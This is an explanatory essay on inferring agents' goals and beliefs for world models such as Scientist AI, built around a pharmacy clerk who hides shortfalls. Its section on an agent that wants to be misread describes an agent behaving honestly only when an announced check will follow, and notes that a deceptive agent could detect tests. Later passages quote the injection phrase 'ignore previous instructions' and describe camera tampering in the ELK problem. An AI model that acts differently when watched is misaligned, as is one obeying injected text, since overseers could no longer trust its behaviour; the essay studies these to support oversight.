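A single strange pair of rewards is enough to break Skalse and Abate's guarantees. Goal B takes more bits to write down than goal A, so a simplicity prior would give it less probability. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

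The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under certain assumptions, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They tested this with simulated agents that were shortsighted or overestimated their control, and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as the model changed from a near-perfect pilot to one that flew like them.

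However, Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which sets the ambiguity aside, and each of their tests had only one unknown number. Their result is therefore more reassuring for a clerk with a short list of possible goals than for an agent that could want almost anything. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality can also do harm. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every agent as noisily rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. One shortsighted agent went to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. Treating that agent as noisily rational led to the inference that it did not think the distant reward was much better.

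### The planner-reward theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that a world model can't learn both what the clerk wants and how the clerk chooses by picking the simplest candidate explanation. The paper describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the data if its planner, given its reward, produces exactly the policy that the observer sees.

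Without a prior, every reward is compatible, since there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces the observed policy anyway. The theorem concerns what happens when shorter pairs get higher priors, as shorter theories do in Scientist AI. The argument has four steps:

1. Any compatible pair generates the policy, because anyone can run the planner on the reward. The shortest pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
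2. A few extra bits turn a description of the policy into any of three "degenerate" pairs. One has a planner that ignores its reward, and a reward of zero for everything. Another has a rational planner, and a trivial reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The last has an anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, and the same trivial reward with its sign reversed.
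3. These pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible length, whatever the person is really like.
4. Reversing both halves of the true pair also takes only a few bits. A planner that minimises the negative of a reward does exactly what a planner that maximises the reward does.

A clerk who wants accurate books and chooses well makes the same entries as a clerk who wants inaccurate books and always picks the entry that serves that goal worst. The two would behave identically in every pharmacy, with or without an audit, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that penalizing slow programs would not solve the problem.

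Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it must describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include facts like these. This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because the shortest description of what people do may well contain their goals and their ways of choosing. In that case, the true pair would be about as short as its rivals.

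Even then, the pairs would be close to tied on simplicity. If the true pair were ten bits simpler, that would favour it by about 1,000 to 1, but the theorem doesn't establish which pair is simpler, and the answer can depend on the description language, as it could for the thermostat.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The most useful one is that people usually choose what serves their goals, which makes the clerk who always chooses badly very unlikely. Designers can build this assumption into a world model too, and they should state it.

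Some very large systems already rely on assumptions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. An inferred reward can therefore be useful, but a model doesn't need to represent why anyone dislikes a particular road to give useful directions.

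Observing the agent in several environments removes much of the ambiguity about its rewards, if the model of its planning is right. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action does needs only a few experiments to recover as much of the reward as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two or three environments are enough.

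An agent's real goal is harder to identify when its discount rate is unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a toy problem with two experts, in which every assumed pair of discount rates produced a reward that explained both experts' behavior perfectly. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

The pharmacy's owner can distinguish hiding from misreading by pulling the boxes forward so that nobody could miss a gap. A single entry on a short night then separates the two explanations, which years of ordinary records could not do. A clerk who wants accuracy will now write "short" on such a night with probability 0.953, while a clerk who hides shortfalls will still write "not short" with the same probability. One more false entry raises the probability of hiding from 71% to 98%, and one correct entry lowers it to 11%.

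Sometimes an observer can also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and loses only if Bob has the last two tens. She calls. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident manner that he has the tens. These goals are exact opposites. Her decision procedure would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if its variables mean what their names suggest.

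Asking an agent questions can reveal things about its goal that its behaviour leaves open. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who repeatedly compares pairs of short sequences of events and makes occasional mistakes according to the noisy-rational rule. With unlimited data, these comparisons determine the reward completely, except for events that can't happen. The mistakes help because people make fewer of them when one option is much better, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. The owner could ask the clerk whether a wrong entry that nobody notices is worse than a correct entry that gets the clerk into trouble. An honest clerk's answer is useful evidence, but a clerk who hides shortfalls has a reason to lie.

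When ambiguity remains, the variable should contain the joint posterior over goals and beliefs, as in the model of Ying and colleagues. The clerk's entry would be "hides shortfalls, 71%; wants accuracy but misreads the shelves, 29%". Separate lists for goals and beliefs would lose the connection between them, and a reader might conclude that the clerk could want accuracy and also see the shelves properly, which the data have all but ruled out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a related approach based on the set of feasible rewards. The entry should also record that the 5-to-2 odds come from the prior, or an auditor may mistake them for the result of many nights of evidence.

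Skalse and Abate conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### What an auditor can still conclude

Many of the auditor's questions don't depend on finding the one true goal. The table compares three explanations of the clerk's false entries. "Chooses badly" describes a clerk who wants every night recorded as short but always picks the entry that serves this goal worst.

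| Question | Hides shortfalls | Misreads shelves | Chooses badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the entry on the next short night be false? | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Is the book a useful guide to the stock? | No | No | No |
| Would pulling the boxes forward fix the book? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the clerk mean to deceive the owner? | Yes | No | No |

An owner who only wants to know whether to trust the book can stop after the second question. Answering the third requires an experiment, and answering the fourth requires both an experiment and an assumption about rationality. The fourth question matters most if the owner is thinking of dismissing the clerk.

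Predictions about new circumstances are less secure. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, and ask what it would do for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two world models fit all the system's past behaviour equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%, so the system would choose the first. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so it would choose the second. Past behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices, most easily when the new circumstances were already common in the data. But Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether the system believes its decisions are harmful or unfair.

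Prediction accuracy is also a poor check on what a model's variables contain. Removing the belief variable from the model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* hardly worsened its predictions of goals, because agents believed at most five of the 24 possible destinations were closed. A model like this could store the wrong beliefs for an agent and still predict its goals well.

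### An agent that wants to be misread

An agent that knows how the observer reasons can act so that the observer records the wrong goal. Suppose the owner announces every stocktake, and the clerk hides shortfalls only on nights when no stocktake will follow. On three short nights before announced stocktakes, the clerk writes "short". If the model's only alternative to wanting accuracy is a goal of hiding shortfalls every night, each of these entries divides the odds of that alternative by 20. The odds fall from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 150,000, and the auditor reads "goal: accurate books" and is almost certain it is right. Adding "hides shortfalls when nobody will check" to the list of goals prevents this false confidence, but the announced stocktakes still can't distinguish that goal from honesty.

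Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, an agent can differ from the observer's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. This holds for any finite set of observations. The proof changes the agent's behaviour only at the actions the observer sees. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which is reasonable for ordinary human error, but a deceptive agent could do something similar on purpose.

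The owner and the clerk are also reacting to each other, which makes their goals harder to infer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that preserves the players' strategic behaviour instead of trying to recover a player's exact reward. Observing one fixed pair of policies is not always enough to find even such a reward.

Unannounced stocktakes can help, because a clerk who can't tell which nights the owner will check has to treat them all alike. They work less well on an agent that can detect a test. If the clerk always knows when the owner will check, the checked nights provide no evidence against hiding on the others, so the probability in the variable stays at its initial value.

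## Do the labels keep their meaning when neural networks fill in the variables?

In a hand-built model, an auditor who reads "hides shortfalls, 71%" may doubt the number but knows what it measures. The clerk's Goal variable represents what the clerk wants because the designer wrote every rule that uses it. In a general world model, a neural network would have to fill in the variable, and training only ensures that the result is useful for prediction. The variable may therefore not represent what it is named for. Researchers have studied two ways this can happen in networks with named intermediate variables, and in both the network's final answers can be accurate.

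### Variables that carry more than their names cover

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. In a bird classifier, for example, one network scores a photograph on a list of concepts, such as "black wings", and a second network predicts the species from those scores. People can read the scores to see why the model predicted a species, and can correct a wrong score by hand.

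A concept variable leaks when it carries information that its name doesn't cover. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model gets better at predicting that someone is male by storing the name of a basketball team in its variable for "young". Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

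I(variable; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The variable for one concept can also leak information about a different concept.

Leakage is likely because training rewards a variable for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a variable encoding the whole photograph would still satisfy this training objective. In one of the paper's experiments, networks were trained to identify the shape of an object in an image. The concepts covered everything else that varied between the images, except the object's horizontal and vertical positions. Every concept model scored 100% on the named concepts. The table shows how much the variables reduced uncertainty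 about horizontal position, beyond what the true concepts would explain.

| Network | Unnamed information kept | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| No concept variables | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, weak remedy | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Concept bottleneck, medium remedy | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, strong remedy | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The remedy adds a small network that predicts each variable using only the true value of its concept. Training then penalises any difference between the variable and that prediction. Without the leaked information, accuracy falls to 24.9%, which is roughly what the concepts can support. About 75 points of the ordinary model's accuracy therefore came from information outside the named concepts, although checking each concept individually would have shown them all to be correct. The ordinary model also kept 7.4%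 of the information about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

These were simple, controlled images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the strongest version of the remedy reduced the unnamed information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Text about people's motives is probably more like these photographs than like the simple images.

In the pharmacy, the variable for the clerk's goal could also carry information about whether the owner is away, which is when the porter steals. Suppose a network stores the probability of hiding as 0.7100 when the owner is in and 0.7101 when the owner is away. The part of the network that forecasts shortages uses the last digit, and predicts a shortage with probability 90% on the nights the owner is away. An auditor sees 71% either way. To test what an honest clerk would change, the auditor sets the variable to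 zero. This also removes the last digit, so the forecast might fall back to the average of 10%. An honest clerk would then seem to prevent most of the shortages, and the auditor would blame the clerk for the porter's thefts.

Manual corrections go wrong in real concept models for the same reason. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that replacing a leaky variable with its true value can lower accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues' ordinary models sometimes made more errors as people corrected more concepts.

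Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to remove every leak, because a list of concepts is nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. The alternative is to store the extra information separately, so that correcting a concept does not change that information. In one test on bird photographs, a network had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed variables. Its training included an extra penalty for naming the wrong species when all the named concepts were set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a network without the leak, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as that network's.

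The extra penalty also affected how the network used the concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five variables with the most weight in the prediction. With the penalty, an average of 4.31 of the five matched the list from the network without the leak, compared with 2.01 without the penalty.

This tradeoff works well for identifying birds but less well for auditing agents, because 500 unnamed variables could easily encode a porter. Still, an auditor would rather have the unexplained information in variables marked "unexplained" than in the variable for the clerk's goal.

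Leaks are also hard to test for when the variable is a goal. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the network. The labels then describe the wrong images, so if the final answers are still accurate, the concept variables must be carrying something else. The other replaces the model's concept predictions with the true concepts, and accuracy drops if the model was relying on anything extra. The paper's own model passed both tests, while an older one that learns its concepts without human labels leaked strongly. But both tests need the true concepts, and nobody has a list of what real clerks want, so researchers could run the tests only on simulated clerks whose goals they had programmed.

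### Right answers from the wrong concepts

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns an image into concepts, and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. The training data often give only the answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where the system's answers are accurate and follow the rules, but its concepts are wrong.

The paper's example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian always makes the right decision. If the four combinations of light and pedestrian are equally common, it identifies each concept correctly in only half of the scenes. More data won't expose the error, even if the data include every combination. But if the same network controlled an ambulance, which may pass red lights but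 must stop for pedestrians, it would stop for red lights and not for pedestrians.

A standard test problem, which *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses to explain shortcuts, shows the network two handwritten digits and tells it only their sum. A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the training pairs are always a 2 with a 3, or a 2 with a 4. A network could read each 2 as 1, each 3 as 4 and each 4 as 5:

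2 + 3 = 5, read as 1 + 4 = 5

2 + 4 = 6, read as 1 + 5 = 6

The network gets all of the sums right but none of the digits. Given a 3 and a 4, it will answer 9. Adding training pairs of two 2s with a sum of 4 would rule out this and every other wrong reading of the digits.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning ways to rearrange the concepts without changing any answer. Removing the obvious symmetries may not eliminate the shortcuts. The paper constructs a case in which the rules distinguish between concepts, but a shortcut remains because several concepts can be swapped in a longer cycle.

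The clerk's false entries have the same structure as the driving rule. Apart from slips, an entry made when stock is short is false if the clerk hides shortfalls or misreads the shelves. A network that swapped these two concepts would still predict every entry correctly. This is worse than the ambiguity that left the probabilities at 71% and 29%, because there the designer had fixed what each explanation meant and the probabilities reflected the uncertainty between them. A network with swapped concepts could assign 99% probability to misreading when the clerk is lying, which would lead the auditor to order an eye test instead of dismissing the clerk. A clerk who did misread the shelves would be wrongly dismissed.

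The remedy in *Right for the Right Reasons* is to compare each input with a few labelled examples of each concept while the system learns to satisfy the rules. The pharmacy would need examples of clerks who had confessed to hiding shortfalls and clerks who had failed an eye test. A few examples might help a lot, since the same concept of hiding can be used for every clerk in the world model. Another option is to add a rule that treats the two concepts differently. Pulling the boxes forward prevents misreading but not hiding, so a record of what happened afterwards would distinguish the two.

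### How Scientist AI tries to fix the meaning of a variable

Scientist AI names its latent variables with ordinary sentences. But Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that the wording alone doesn't determine what a variable means inside a trained network. They expect the variable's connections to the rest of the data to determine its meaning, a process they call semantic anchoring.

Anchoring relies on the wording that observations and latent variables share. Most of the training data are communication acts, which record that a named source said something, whether or not it is true. For example, the communication act "The clerk wrote that the shelves were full on Tuesday" contains the wording of the latent variable "The shelves were full on Tuesday". Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn one representation of those words for both uses, because that is the simplest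 way to account for the data.

The design also requires the Explainer to include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever a communication act asserts some claim x. If someone says that the shelves were full, for example, the Predictor has to estimate whether they really were, and training adjusts that estimate according to how well it helps explain the data. Without this rule, the Predictor might be trained on almost no factual sentences about subjects where the data contain only opinions.

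This rule helps less with goals than with shelves, because people often make claims about stock levels, but clerks rarely write that they hide shortfalls. Unless the owner or a colleague has accused the clerk of this, nothing requires the Explainer to consider that goal, so it has to propose the idea itself.

Finally, anchoring depends on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that one fact can compactly explain what many people say. Facts also constrain each other, whereas people can make contradictory statements. If a variable drifted from the ordinary meaning of its name, the theory would need extra bits to describe the difference, and its predictions would have to improve enough to offset them.

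A hidden clause can sometimes save more bits than it takes to write. The pattern in the porter's thefts saved 34.3 bits over 100 nights, while a hidden clause in the clerk's goal would take 20 bits to write. However, a theory in Scientist AI could make the same saving by adding a separate variable called "The owner is away", which would leave the clerk's goal intact for other predictions. A concept bottleneck model can't do this because its list of concepts is fixed. The open vocabulary is probably the design's best protection against leakage, but it protects only the theories. The design has no per-bit penalty on the information in the Predictor's internal variables.

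Anchoring should also help against shortcuts. If the only data are entries in a book, a swap of "hides" and "misreads" goes unnoticed. In a large body of text, people who misread things also buy glasses and apologise, while people who hide things get prosecuted. Each connection removes a possible symmetry. Enough text might remove all of them, but this needs testing, since some cycles survived in the 2026 analysis of shortcuts.

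### What the 2026 paper proves about meaning

Bengio and colleagues reserve "theorem" and "proposition" for formal results, and use "assumption" and "claim" for the rest. None of the theorems or propositions proves that a variable means what its name suggests.

One proposition is that it will become rare for the Predictor to be confident about something when the posterior isn't, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior. Another proposition is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor approaches the probabilities the ideal posterior assigns to statements that can be deduced from the data. This covers a mathematical theorem but not the clerk's goal, because intentions can't be observed and generally can't be deduced.

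The paper gets around this by using statements about the posterior, such as "The probability that the clerk wants to hide shortfalls is below 10%." The prior and the data determine whether such a statement is true, so a Predictor with enough computing power could learn to judge it correctly. But the answer helps the owner only if the Predictor interprets "wants to hide shortfalls" as the owner does. The paper therefore assumes adequate natural language semantics, meaning that with enough data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence unless the data justify it. When the meaning is unclear, the Predictor should be uncertain.

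The argument for this assumption is that today's language models already understand language well, and that a good Predictor would inherit this ability. Bengio and colleagues add that understanding language doesn't by itself guarantee that a latent variable refers to the right thing. They also argue that drifting meanings would endanger people only if many of the resulting errors happened to contribute to the same harm.

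The paper leaves testing to future experiments. It suggests checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of a sentence, whether it respects contradictions and entailments, and whether it can use factual syntax on subjects where it has seen mostly communication acts. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest. He named drift in the meaning of latent variables, said he couldn't completely rule it out, and proposed comparing the variables' meanings with those of an ordinary language model.

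Tests like these should be good at catching shortcuts. A clerk who misreads the shelves believes the entry is correct, while one who hides a shortfall doesn't, so a Predictor that had swapped the two would probably fail an entailment test. The tests are less suited to catching leaks, because the network that stored the owner's absence in the fourth decimal place could give 71% for every paraphrase and translation, and so pass.

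### Do language models already keep track of who believes what?

A language model has no agent variables, but it learns from much the same text that a Predictor would, and it can answer questions about what Sally believes. Researchers have looked inside such models to find out how. The model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, which update a list of numbers for each token. If an experimenter copies some of the numbers computed for one story into the model while it processes another, and the answer changes, the copied numbers must carry information that affects the answer.

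*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories about two people who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct solves this in steps. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and attaches the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the drink with matching marks and finds that it is the second drink. It then looks back again to fetch the word "coffee". If the story mentions that Bob can see Carla, another lookback adds what she did to what he knows.

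The best evidence for these steps comes from copying numbers from a second story into the original. In the second story, the people and containers appear in the opposite order and the answer is tea. Copying the last token's numbers after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 test stories. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which was the wrong answer in the original story and didn't appear in the second. At that stage the numbers represented "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

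Prakash and colleagues tested only stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the result shows how the model succeeds but not how often. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can also read a character's belief from the internal activity of two smaller models, and that altering this activity changes the models' answers. It also reports that the internal representation of a character's belief can shift even when the prompt changes in an irrelevant way, while the representation of what is really true stays fairly stable across prompt changes.

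Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps a belief apart from the truth. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Replacing the contents of a small part of the model's internal state changed its answer about which colour Anna believes the cup is. The same replacement worked 89–95% as well on questions about the cup's real colour. That part stores a colour without marking it as a belief. A separate part, active when the model reads the question, selects whether to report the belief or the reality. Changing this second part could switch the answer between blue and red without changing either stored colour. The pattern held in three families of models with about 7 billion parameters.

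The mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to minds either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with out-of-date photographs and copied lists in Python code. A photograph of a marble in a basket still shows it there after someone moves the marble, and a copied list keeps its old contents after the original changes. In the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same components detected the mismatch in all three cases. The components' effects on beliefs and on code had a correlation of 0.90.

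Sahin and colleagues then added the internal signal for "out of date" from one kind of question to another. The signal from photograph questions shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief questions' own signal. The transfer was weaker in other directions, and on code questions the belief signal had only 36% of the effect of the code signal. The different kinds of question therefore share components, but those components may not do all the same things in each. *Mechanist* (2026) reports components in the Pythia family of models that matter particularly for beliefs attributed to other people, and traces how they form during training.

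Language models keep some record of who believes what, at least in short stories, but this record is much less usable than an agent variable. An auditor who inspected the model before anyone asked a question might find "blue", but couldn't tell whether that was the colour of the cup or Anna's mistaken belief about it. Someone looking for the part of the model that deals with other minds would find components that also respond to photographs and Python code. The records can't be looked up by name, so researchers located them with specially matched stories and would have to search again in a new model.

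An agent variable for Anna would hold her belief whether or not anyone asked about it, and every prediction about her would use it. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model re-reads the belief from the text when a question requires it and has no dedicated store for it. Their stories also contain no goals and don't test whether the record of Anna's belief affects predictions of what she will do.

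Internal records could still help to check a label. Suppose a Predictor assigns a probability of 95% to the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue." Researchers could find the record of the colour and change it to red. If the probability stays at 95%, the Predictor is computing it from something else.

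## How can labelled agents be kept out of answers?

Suppose the labels keep their meaning, so the variable for the clerk's goal represents what the clerk wants. The owner asks whether the shelves are short tonight. Tonight's entry in the book is "not short", but because of the two earlier false entries, the model gives a 95.5% probability that the clerk hides shortfalls. The owner doesn't want the clerk's wishes to shape the answer.

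Taking the clerk out of the model gives the clerk more influence over the answer. An agent is present in an explanation if a theory uses the agent's goals or beliefs to account for the data, and it influences an answer if a different action by the agent would have changed that answer. When the model includes the clerk's goal, the chance of a shortfall is 9.6% if the clerk writes "not short" and 17% if the clerk writes "short", a difference of less than eight percentage points. When the model leaves out the goal and assumes the clerk is accurate, the chances are 0.55% and 69%, so the clerk can move the answer by more than 68 percentage points by lying.

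### Four ways to handle the clerk's goal

The model can average over the clerk's goal, fix it by intervention, delete it, or refuse questions that involve it.

Averaging keeps both possible goals and weights each by its probability:

P("not short" | shelves short) = 0.955 × 0.953 + 0.045 × 0.047 = 0.912

P("not short" | shelves full) = 0.953

P(shelves short | "not short") = (0.1 × 0.912) ÷ (0.1 × 0.912 + 0.9 × 0.953) = 0.096

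A figure so close to the 10% base rate is the right response to a clerk who would probably have written "not short" anyway.

Deleting the goal and assuming an accurate clerk replaces the 0.912 with the probability of a slip:

P(shelves short | "not short") = (0.1 × 0.0474) ÷ (0.1 × 0.0474 + 0.9 × 0.9526) = 0.0055

Over 1,000 nights like this one, the owner should expect about 96 shortfalls, but the model without the goal predicts five or six.

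A more careful deletion averages over the goal once, keeps the 0.912 and discards the rest. Tonight's answer is still 9.6%. But suppose the next stocktake finds short shelves on a night when the clerk wrote "short". That honest entry lowers the probability of hiding to 51%, so the full model would give a 5.6% chance of a shortfall after a "not short" entry. The reduced model would still give 9.6%, because it no longer has a goal variable to update.

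An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Setting the clerk's goal to accuracy from tonight onwards gives 0.55%, the same figure as deletion. Here the figure is correct, because it answers the hypothetical question of how likely a shortfall would be if an honest clerk had written this entry. An owner thinking of hiring a new clerk might well want to know that. The intervention also leaves earlier nights alone. For an unaudited "not short" entry from last week, the model would still give 9.6%, whereas deletion changes the answer for every night in the book.

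Refusing to answer leaves the owner with only the 10% base rate. The owner loses little tonight, because the entry is almost worthless as evidence. With an honest clerk, the owner would lose most of the information in the book.

| Operation | What the result means | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the goal | The chance given everything known about the clerk | 9.6% |
| Fix the goal at accuracy | The chance if an honest clerk had written the entry | 0.55% |
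| Delete the goal, assume accuracy | Presented as the actual chance, but wrong | 0.55% |
| Refuse | No answer, so the owner falls back on the base rate | (10%) |

The error from deletion is worse if the system turns probabilities into verdicts. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes using a predictor to classify claims as "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on how close their probabilities are to 0 or 1. With cut-offs at 5% and 95%, averaging over the clerk's goal returns "unknown" for the claim that the shelves are short, while deletion returns "false".

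### Turning sources into communication acts

Scientist AI keeps agents in its theories and averages over them. Its main protection against their influence is a step in preparing the training data that LawZero calls contextualization. Bengio and colleagues require every record to be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, is stored as a communication act, with a record of who said it, where and when.

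In the pharmacy, an auditor's report would be a communication act, like the clerk's entries, because auditors can also lie or miscount. A reading from electronic scales under the shelves could count as a factual observation.

The conversion also handles text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" makes no claim about the world, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" does. Similarly, people disagree about whether moral claims such as "torture is wrong" can be true in the way a measurement can, but they can agree that a particular person made such a claim.

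Fornasiere and colleagues consider an internet flooded with posts claiming that the Earth is flat. A model that treats text as fact would learn that the Earth is flat, and each new post would make the error harder to correct. A model trained on contextualized data would learn about the people who write the posts, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

Attribution alone doesn't produce this result, because the model also has to learn how the posts are related. If each post counted as independent evidence and raised the odds of a flat Earth by only 1%, a thousand posts would multiply the odds by about 21,000. But if one organised campaign wrote them all, they should count as little more than a single post. A theory can make that correction only if it represents the campaign, so here too a good answer about the world depends on including the agent in the explanation.

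Contextualization may also help against prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text an AI system reads. A line such as "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that some web page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but it doesn't rule out attacks on the software that converts the data.

The 2026 paper specifies what that software must do but doesn't provide an algorithm. If the software mistakenly recorded tonight's "not short" as a factual observation, the model would put the chance of a shortfall at zero, which is even worse than deleting the clerk's goal. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend data-quality checks and greater uncertainty where safety is at stake.

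### Asking in factual form

Users can also ask a question in two ways, matching the two kinds of record. "Will the clerk write that the shelves are short?" is about a communication act. "Are the shelves short?" is in factual form and is about the world. Before the clerk has written anything tonight, the probability of a yes is 5.1% for the first question and 10% for the second, because the clerk would probably conceal a shortfall.

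An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so its answer to either question may reflect what a person would write. In his talk, Bengio presents the factual form as a way to find out what the AI system itself has concluded.

Like the 2025 paper, the 2026 paper names the speakers but leaves the system to learn their intentions, and doesn't require a typed variable for each agent's goals and beliefs. This omission could matter, depending on what the system learns about each speaker. Bengio and colleagues expect details of the source to help the system weight sources by reliability. A clerk who hides every shortfall still makes a correct entry on 86% of nights, because the shelves are usually full. If the system stored only that percentage and assumed that errors were equally likely in both directions, it would calculate:

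P(shelves short | "not short") = (0.1 × 0.138) ÷ (0.1 × 0.138 + 0.9 × 0.862) = 0.017

The result is 1.7% instead of 9.6%. To do better, the system has to learn that the clerk's errors fall mostly on short nights. It might learn this without being told to look for a goal, since the pattern improves its predictions, but a typed variable would guarantee that it considers whether the clerk has one. But a general world model would then need a goal variable for the author of every web page, and most authors write too little for anyone to infer much about them.

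### Agents who read the answer

Some agents affect an answer because they react to it. Suppose the pharmacy publishes the chance that it will run out of paracetamol tomorrow. The chance is 10% if nobody sees a forecast, but customers stock up when they expect a shortage, so publishing a forecast of q raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.5q. A model that leaves out this reaction would give a forecast of 10%, and publishing it would raise the true chance to 15%. The only forecast that stays correct once published is 20%, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

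Scientist AI treats its own published answer as an intervention. If the question is how likely a shortage is, the Predictor estimates the chance of one if the system were to publish 10%, 20% or any other figure. Separate code then looks for a figure that matches the estimate for publishing it. Sometimes several figures match, as when a bank would survive a reassuring forecast but fail after an alarming one. Bengio and colleagues want explicit, audited criteria to settle such cases, so that the choice between outcomes is never left to the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately estimating the effects of publishing each figure is still an open problem.

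### The human simulator

An answer can also come from a modelled person when the question is about the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in 2021 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem for an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The system's internal state may contain the information that somebody has tampered with a camera, and the problem is to train the system to report this.

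ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* compares two ways a trained system could answer. Direct translation takes what the AI's model contains about hidden facts and expresses it in terms of a human's model of the world. The human simulator translates only the observations, then works out what a person who had made them would conclude and answers with that.

Suppose the world model's data include the stocktake that exposed the clerk, but the owner hasn't read the report yet. An owner who still gives the clerk a 95% chance of being honest would put the chance of a shortfall tonight at 1.1%. A human simulator would answer 1.1%, while direct translation would give 9.6%. Training on questions people have already answered correctly can't separate the two methods, because both give the same answers to those questions. ARC worries that a search for any method that fits the training data may find the human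 simulator.

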